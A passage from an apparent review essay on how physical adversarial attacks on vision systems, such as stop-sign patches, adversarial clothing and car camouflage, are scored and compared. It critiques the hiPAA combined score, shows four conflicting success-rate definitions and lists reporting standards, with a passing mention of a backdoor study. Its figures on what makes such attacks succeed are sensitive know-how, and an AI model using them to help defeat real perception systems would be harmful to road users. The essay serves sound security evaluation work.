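Its other stated limit is that the effectiveness scores draw on original papers that used different datasets, measures and experiments. Dividing by the clean accuracy only partly corrects for this. The team advises readers to interpret the scores cautiously and calls for standard tests for each task.

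The 2018 stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues shows how much the choice of test result can change the total. The survey gives the attack an effectiveness of 0.85, which matches its success indoors against YOLO v2. Using the 72.5% for the poster outdoors against YOLO v2 would lower the total from 0.76 to 0.72. Using the 18.9% for the stickers outdoors against Faster R-CNN would lower it to 0.56, moving the attack from third to last of the ten in its group. Whichever result is used, nobody can calculate the relative drop that the formula requires, because there is no count for a clean sign.

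Some effectiveness scores may not describe physical attacks. RWAEs, which uses a large patch to attack models that label every pixel, scores 1.00, even though it became much weaker in the real world, according to the survey's text.

A weighted sum also lets strength in one part make up for failure in another. An unaltered stop sign, for example, has zero effectiveness as an attack, but it could score 1 for stealth, aesthetics, practicability and economics. If a team tested it under all six robustness factors, its total would be 0.70, more than the 0.66 of AdvPatch.

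Multiplying the parts would give the unaltered sign a score of zero. It would also give zero to InvisPerturb, an attack that exploits the way a camera scans an image line by line and scores 0.94 for effectiveness but 0.00 for economics. A minimum level of effectiveness would exclude the unaltered sign without penalising an expensive attack that works. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), similarly advises researchers not to present an attack that rarely works as a stealthy success without qualification.

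### Reporting a profile instead

The alternative to a total is a profile, which gives each quality its own score. Readers can then combine the scores with any weights they choose, which they can't do with only a total because the separate scores can't be recovered from it. The survey lists the six scores beside most of its totals, so readers can recalculate the ranking of AdvPatch and ACS.

Panebianco et al. (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, score digital attacks separately on resistance to image compression, stealth against automatic detectors and stealth against human inspectors. They measure resistance to compression by compressing the attacked images and counting how many lose their effect. hiPAA would record only that someone had tried compression, not the result.

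Even a single property may need several measures. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine indices of image quality because they can give conflicting results for the same image and an attacker can optimise an image to score well on one of them. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* treats such conflicts as useful because they often show where an attack has left traces.

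A profile has drawbacks too. A reader can't tell from nine conflicting indices which attack to worry about, and a team can emphasise whichever index favours its own method. A profile also doesn't correct a badly measured component. Reporting hiPAA's robustness score separately would still not show how the attack performed at an angle.

Researchers could easily have adopted hiPAA, because the team released its scores and code on GitHub in December 2024 (*PAA* by weihui1308). Later work seems to have moved away from a combined score. *VIPA*, from November 2026, lists four measures of stealth in separate columns beside its success rates, and Yuan and Zhang break success down by view. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* credits the Wei survey with historical breadth but proposes reporting persistence over time, agreement between visible and thermal cameras, variation in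 camera and distance, and the realism of the object carrying the attack. A year after hiPAA appeared, Bagley and colleagues complained that physical testing was still often unsystematic. They responded with their screen-based rig, whose scores are comparable only within the same set-up.

Adding a new attack to the published ranking requires human ratings as well as running the code. Because 30 new raters might judge more or less strictly than the original 30, the attack's designers would also have to show them some of the old attacks to put the new one on the same scale.

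## What the measures share, where they differ and why none is standard

A combined score such as hiPAA must draw on tests that differ in almost every respect. The table lists the nine measures and benchmarks covered so far and the most important thing each one leaves out.

| Measure | Quality scored | One success | Setting | Held fixed | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction rate | Surviving print and camera | A printed image that still fools the model (a low rate is good for the attacker) | Prints and a phone | Room, rough camera position | How often the attack worked to begin with |
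| Naturalness ratings (PAN) | Stealth | No yes or no, only a rating from 1 to 5 | Simulated cars, human raters | Views, viewing time | Whether a passer-by would notice or act |
| Transfer rate | Transferability | An image that fools an unseen model | Mostly image files | The attacked images | Depends on which victims the team picks |
| REAP | Effectiveness on real streets | A sign found without the patch, then missed or mislabelled | Photographs with rendered patches | Street, sign, patch size | One view of each sign |
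| PADetBench and ALLUDE | Physical robustness | A drop in recall or mAP | Simulator | Everything except the pattern | No check against printed copies |
| AdvScene | Range of working views | One view in which the patch works | Reconstructed real scenes | Patch and scene | Too optimistic beyond 3 metres |
| SysHA and SysAA | Effect on a whole approach to a sign | One approach on which the attack works | Formulas, alongside tests on cars | Speed, memory time | Treats moments as independent |
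| Violation rate | Driving outcome | One run across the stop line | Printed signs, then a simulated car | Brakes, planner, road | Holds for one vehicle and scenario |
| hiPAA | Six qualities together | None, only a weighted sum | Published results and 30 raters | Weights | Counts the conditions a team tried, whatever the result |

Each measure depends on someone's choice of photographs, raters, victim models or drives. A high score can therefore come from a strong attack or from easy cases.

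The measures differ most in what counts as one trial. A ten-second drive towards a stop sign gives 300 trials if a team scores every frame of a 30-frame-per-second video, but one trial if it records only whether the car displayed the sign. Converting between the resulting rates requires knowing how the failures cluster in time.

### One patch, four success rates

Definitions alone can change a score considerably. Suppose a team photographs 100 signs, and the detector finds 80 of them without a patch and 50 with one. Of those 50, 48 are among the original 80, and the other two are signs it missed without the patch.

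| Definition of success rate | Calculation | Result | Example of its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all patched signs missed | 50/100 | 50% | Retroreflective patches on two Japanese cars |
| Share lost among signs found clean | 32/80 | 40% | REAP |
| Relative drop in signs found | 1 − 50/80 | 37.5% | PADetBench |
| Rise in the share missed | 50% − 20% | 30% | AdvScene's attack gain |

All four are valid, but they measure slightly different things. The first is the chance that a car misses a patched sign, including signs it would have missed without the patch. The second tracks individual signs, while the third offsets two of the losses with the two new detections. The fourth is the number of extra misses as a share of all signs.

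In symbols, let $N$ be the number of signs, $D$ the number found clean, $P$ the number found with the patch, and $B$ the number found both times. The four rates, in the same order, are

$$1-\frac{P}{N},\qquad 1-\frac{B}{D},\qquad 1-\frac{P}{D},\qquad \frac{D-P}{N}$$

If the detector finds every clean sign, then $D=N$ and $B=P$, and all four rates are equal. The rates diverge as the detector misses more clean signs. Suppose a weaker detector finds 40 clean signs and 25 patched ones, with 24 signs found both clean and patched. The second and third rates are still 40% and 37.5%, but the first has risen to 75% and the fourth has fallen to 15%, so a paper could report either 75% or 15% for the same photographs.

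### Why the numbers would disagree anyway

A common formula would leave most of the other differences in place. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022) cover 69 papers in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*. For three car camouflages, they report average drops in detector performance of 26% (DAS), 47.5% (DTA) and 54% (FCA, their own design). The DAS and FCA figures are roughly comparable because both teams used similar physical tests and the same detectors. The DTA figure can't be reliably ranked against them because that team 3D-printed its car, photographed it every 45° and used two other detectors. All three teams used small models instead of real cars, which Wang, Yao and colleagues call "far away from a realistic attack on the vehicle".

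Researchers mention materials, including the printer and the cloth, more often than any other cause, and their effect is the hardest to isolate. In one test that Guesmi and colleagues describe, the material made little difference. Thirty people wore masks with an adversarial pattern, and a face recognition model's accuracy fell from 74.8% to 5.7% with paper masks and to 4.6% with fabric ones. The same team made both kinds, so the comparison doesn't show how results would change if another team made the masks with a different printer.

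Distance, angle and light have larger documented effects. The 2018 stop-sign poster did 13 points better indoors than outdoors, with the same print and detector. Papers also test over different ranges of distance and angle. According to Wang and colleagues, a pattern projected onto traffic signs fooled detectors 77% of the time from 1 to 12 metres and up to 30° to either side, while a set of adversarial clothes succeeded 81% of the time at angles from 0° to 180°. The two rates are close, but the clothes were also tested from the side and from behind.

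Patch size can matter as much. One attack on segmentation models used a 1 by 2 metre poster, about 31 times the area of REAP's small patch. The tests in *Suppress with a Patch* showed that success can depend on far smaller differences in size.

Confidence thresholds are easier to fix, since a team only has to state them. The sticker team's 2018 study used different thresholds for its two detectors, so even its own results are hard to compare. Research on hiding people has moved towards a convention for the overlap between boxes. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods in the Physical World* (2025) requires an overlap of 0.5 because earlier clothing studies did.

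Using an older, conventional detector makes results easier to compare with earlier work, but those results may be a poor guide to how an attack performs on detectors in use today. Bagley and colleagues designed their patches on YOLOv2, by then about nine years old, to allow such comparisons. On that detector, AdvPatch beats random noise by 67 points of average precision, but on YOLOv5x, a larger and newer model, it does so by only 8. Some of that drop is ordinary loss in transfer, because AdvPatch was also designed on YOLOv2.

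Physical tests are also small. The 2025 clothing study used two actors, aged 22 and 28 and between 178 and 188 centimetres tall, and averaged their results. It cannot show how well the pattern works on a short person, whose shirt shows less of it. The study also uses different measures for image files and sewn clothes. For image files it reports average precision, which fell from 88.5% with a random texture to 0.03% with the adversarial one on an undefended Faster R-CNN. For the sewn clothes it reports a success rate. Both choices follow earlier papers, which helps with comparison across studies, but a reader can't subtract one figure from the other to see how much the sewing and the camera weakened the attack.

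Missing code makes all of this harder to fix later. The 2023 tables of Guesmi and colleagues link to code for 7 of 13 attacks on face recognition and for none of the 5 on depth estimation. Without code, other teams have to rebuild an attack from its description, as the commercial-car team did, and can't be sure that the copy is as strong as the original. Lian and colleagues chose attacks for the PADetBench benchmark partly because they were easy to reproduce, which is sensible but favours attacks whose designers shared their work.

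The last cause is that attacks have different aims, which more careful experiments cannot change. An attack on depth estimation made a model misjudge distances by more than six metres on average. An attack on crowd counting added up to 100 people to the count in 80% of samples. hiPAA nevertheless rates both on the same effectiveness scale, giving the depth attack 0.94 and the crowd attack 1.00, although one error is in metres and the other in people. Wei and colleagues point out that for segmentation it is hard even to define a successful attack. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* describes attacks that make a tracker swap two people's identities. Both people stay detected throughout, so measuring recall would not reveal the attack.

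### What the surveys asked for and what they got

Three surveys asked for specific changes to how attacks are tested. In 2022, Wang and colleagues called for a public dataset, a physical test with movement, and a test in an open simulator such as CARLA where any team could submit its pattern. Most experiments photographed a stationary object from chosen spots, whereas a real object changes size as it enters and leaves the camera's view. In 2023, Guesmi and colleagues asked for a benchmark with varied light, camera angles and poses, and for stealth scores that combine image measures with human studies. Their tables list every physical test on face recognition, segmentation and depth estimation as static. In 2024, Wei and colleagues called for a separate protocol for each task.

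Researchers have since built much of this. REAP supplied a public dataset for road signs in the same year as the first request. PADetBench is close to the simulator the 2022 survey described, because its code is public and a new pattern can go through the same steps as the original 23. But each team runs the code itself and can change the weather or the angles before reporting a score. Researchers have also run moving tests on commercial cars, mostly at walking or jogging pace. Bagley's rig provides a protocol for one task, hiding people.

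Researchers have still not agreed on a standard measure. The three transfer studies from 2024 to 2026 had almost no victims, distances or scores in common, and in November 2026 *VIPA* still averaged across its own set of 20 camera positions. According to the surveillance review of April 2026, protocols "remain uneven". Khan, Islam and Hasan found real-world tests in only 15 of the 48 vehicle studies they reviewed, and even fewer with tests in varied weather. The same problem exists in the related field of robots that run on large general-purpose models. The comparison tables in *SoK: Security and Privacy of Foundation-Model-Powered Robots* (2026) use qualitative labels where the published results do not allow anything more precise.

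Research on digital attacks is closer to a standard measure. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) presents AttackBench, which runs attacks on image files under one protocol and ranks them by effectiveness and efficiency on a public leaderboard that its makers keep updating. It ranks implementations because two programs for the same attack can differ in strength. A leaderboard for physical attacks would have the same problem, and it would also have to account for differences between printed signs, whereas everyone who downloads an image file gets an identical copy.

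Official bodies could settle some of this. The most relevant document for the research here is a taxonomy and terminology of attacks and mitigations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which Bagley and colleagues cite when they define evasion attacks. Common terms would help because the field uses "robustness" in two senses. But the taxonomy is not a test procedure, which would have to specify details such as distances, lighting and the number of trials.

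### Rival remedies

Yuan and Zhang compare the existing settings on whether they represent a real place, whether researchers can control the view, and whether an attack behaves as it would in reality. Photographs give little control over the view, patches pasted onto images behave unrealistically, and simulators do not represent a particular real place. They give their own AdvScene no low marks, although it overstated success at long distances.

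A shared simulator is the best remedy for unequal conditions, because every attack meets the same frames. The main worry is that its rankings may be wrong. Khan, Islam and Hasan argue that platforms such as CARLA are designed for developing driving functions and lack built-in support for physical attacks under realistic conditions. Their examples are lasers and lidar, where a simulator would have to model wavelengths, pulse timing and saturated sensors. A printed patch is easier to simulate, since it mainly requires faithful colour and light. Still, CAMOU came first among vehicle attacks in one simulator and last of three published camouflages in the other. Even if a simulator only has to rank attacks correctly, neither PADetBench nor ALLUDE has checked its ranking against printed copies.

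A shared set of photographs shows real streets, but each photograph fixes one view. The format also suits flat patches on flat signs, because a flat patch can be pasted into a photograph by matching its four corners. A paint pattern that covers a whole car cannot be added this way, and Lian and colleagues list the move from flat patches to patterns that wrap a whole object among the reasons fair comparison has become harder. This limit hardly matters for road signs, which account for a large part of the research. For clothing and vehicles, a photograph set would need the kind of 3D reconstruction that AdvScene uses, and it would inherit the errors of that reconstruction.

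A combined score makes people state their priorities when they choose between attacks. But hiPAA's effectiveness scores come from tests that don't match, so it needs common tests first and can't replace them.

Separate protocols for each task would let researchers measure depth errors in metres and missed signs as a percentage. But an attacker often doesn't know which task a system performs, which Wang and colleagues give as a reason for attacks that work on several tasks at once. Isolated protocols would never test such an attack. There would also be many protocols, since the Wei survey counts 15 tasks. Both problems shrink if one team prints a pattern once, photographs it under fixed conditions, and runs the same photographs through a classifier, a detector and a depth model, scoring each in its own units. The printing and lighting are then the same for every task, even where the scores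 can't be compared.

Tests of deployed products bear most directly on safety, but they are the least repeatable, and when an attack on a closed system fails, researchers cannot tell why. According to Khan, Islam and Hasan, most academic laboratories cannot run realistic road tests because they require closed tracks, safety drivers and instrumented cars. Product tests are therefore a poor way to rank attacks but a good way to check the results of cheaper tests. Tests of five pairs of car and sign were enough to show that published transfer rates poorly predicted how attacks would perform on those cars.

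Used that way, the remedies complement each other. A simulator or photograph set can rank many attacks with little effort, printed copies can check whether the ranking holds, and a few product tests can show whether any of the attacks affect the driver. This only works if readers can relate the results of each stage to the next, and most papers leave out some of the information needed to do that.

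### The minimum a paper would have to report

A team does not have to join a common benchmark to make its results comparable. It has to publish enough for someone else to recalculate them:

1. The four counts $N$, $D$, $P$ and $B$ for each range of distance and angle. From these a reader can work out any of the four success rates, and can weight the ranges for a particular car or camera.
2. The same counts for a control of equal size, such as a grey square or random noise. If the square alone hid 12 of the 80 signs in the example above, 15 of the patch's 40 percentage points could come from covering the sign.
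3. The rule for a success: hiding or appearing, any wrong label or a chosen one, the confidence threshold and the required overlap.
4. The exact version of every victim model, and which models the team used to design the attack. At least one victim should be new to the attack, and at least one should be current. An old detector can stay in for the sake of comparison.
5. The size of the patch and of the object in centimetres, the material and the printer. For a model car, the scale.
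6. The camera, the speed and the light. The commercial-car study measured light in lux, which is more useful than "a sunny day".
7. The number of independent prints, people, places and sessions, separately from the number of frames. Even if all 80 photographs in the example were independent, 32 losses would fit a true rate anywhere from about 30% to 51%. If they came from five videos, the range would be much wider.
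8. For an attack on video, how long each failure lasted, or simply the sequence of hits and misses. SysHA, a tracker with different settings and a braking simulation all need it.
9. For any claim of stealth, the question that raters answered, how many there were, and their rating of a clean object under the same conditions. The paper should also say what carries the attack and whether it is always active. A large board, a shirt and a garment that someone can switch on pose different problems for an observer.
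10. The pattern itself, as a file that another team can print.

Most of these items only require record-keeping and fit in a table and an appendix. The controls and the clean photographs need extra time outdoors. The only serious objection is to the last item, because an attacker can print the file too. A team whose pattern works on a product now on the road has good reason to withhold it until the manufacturer has responded. That reason is weak for a patch designed on YOLOv2, and it doesn't apply to the other nine items.
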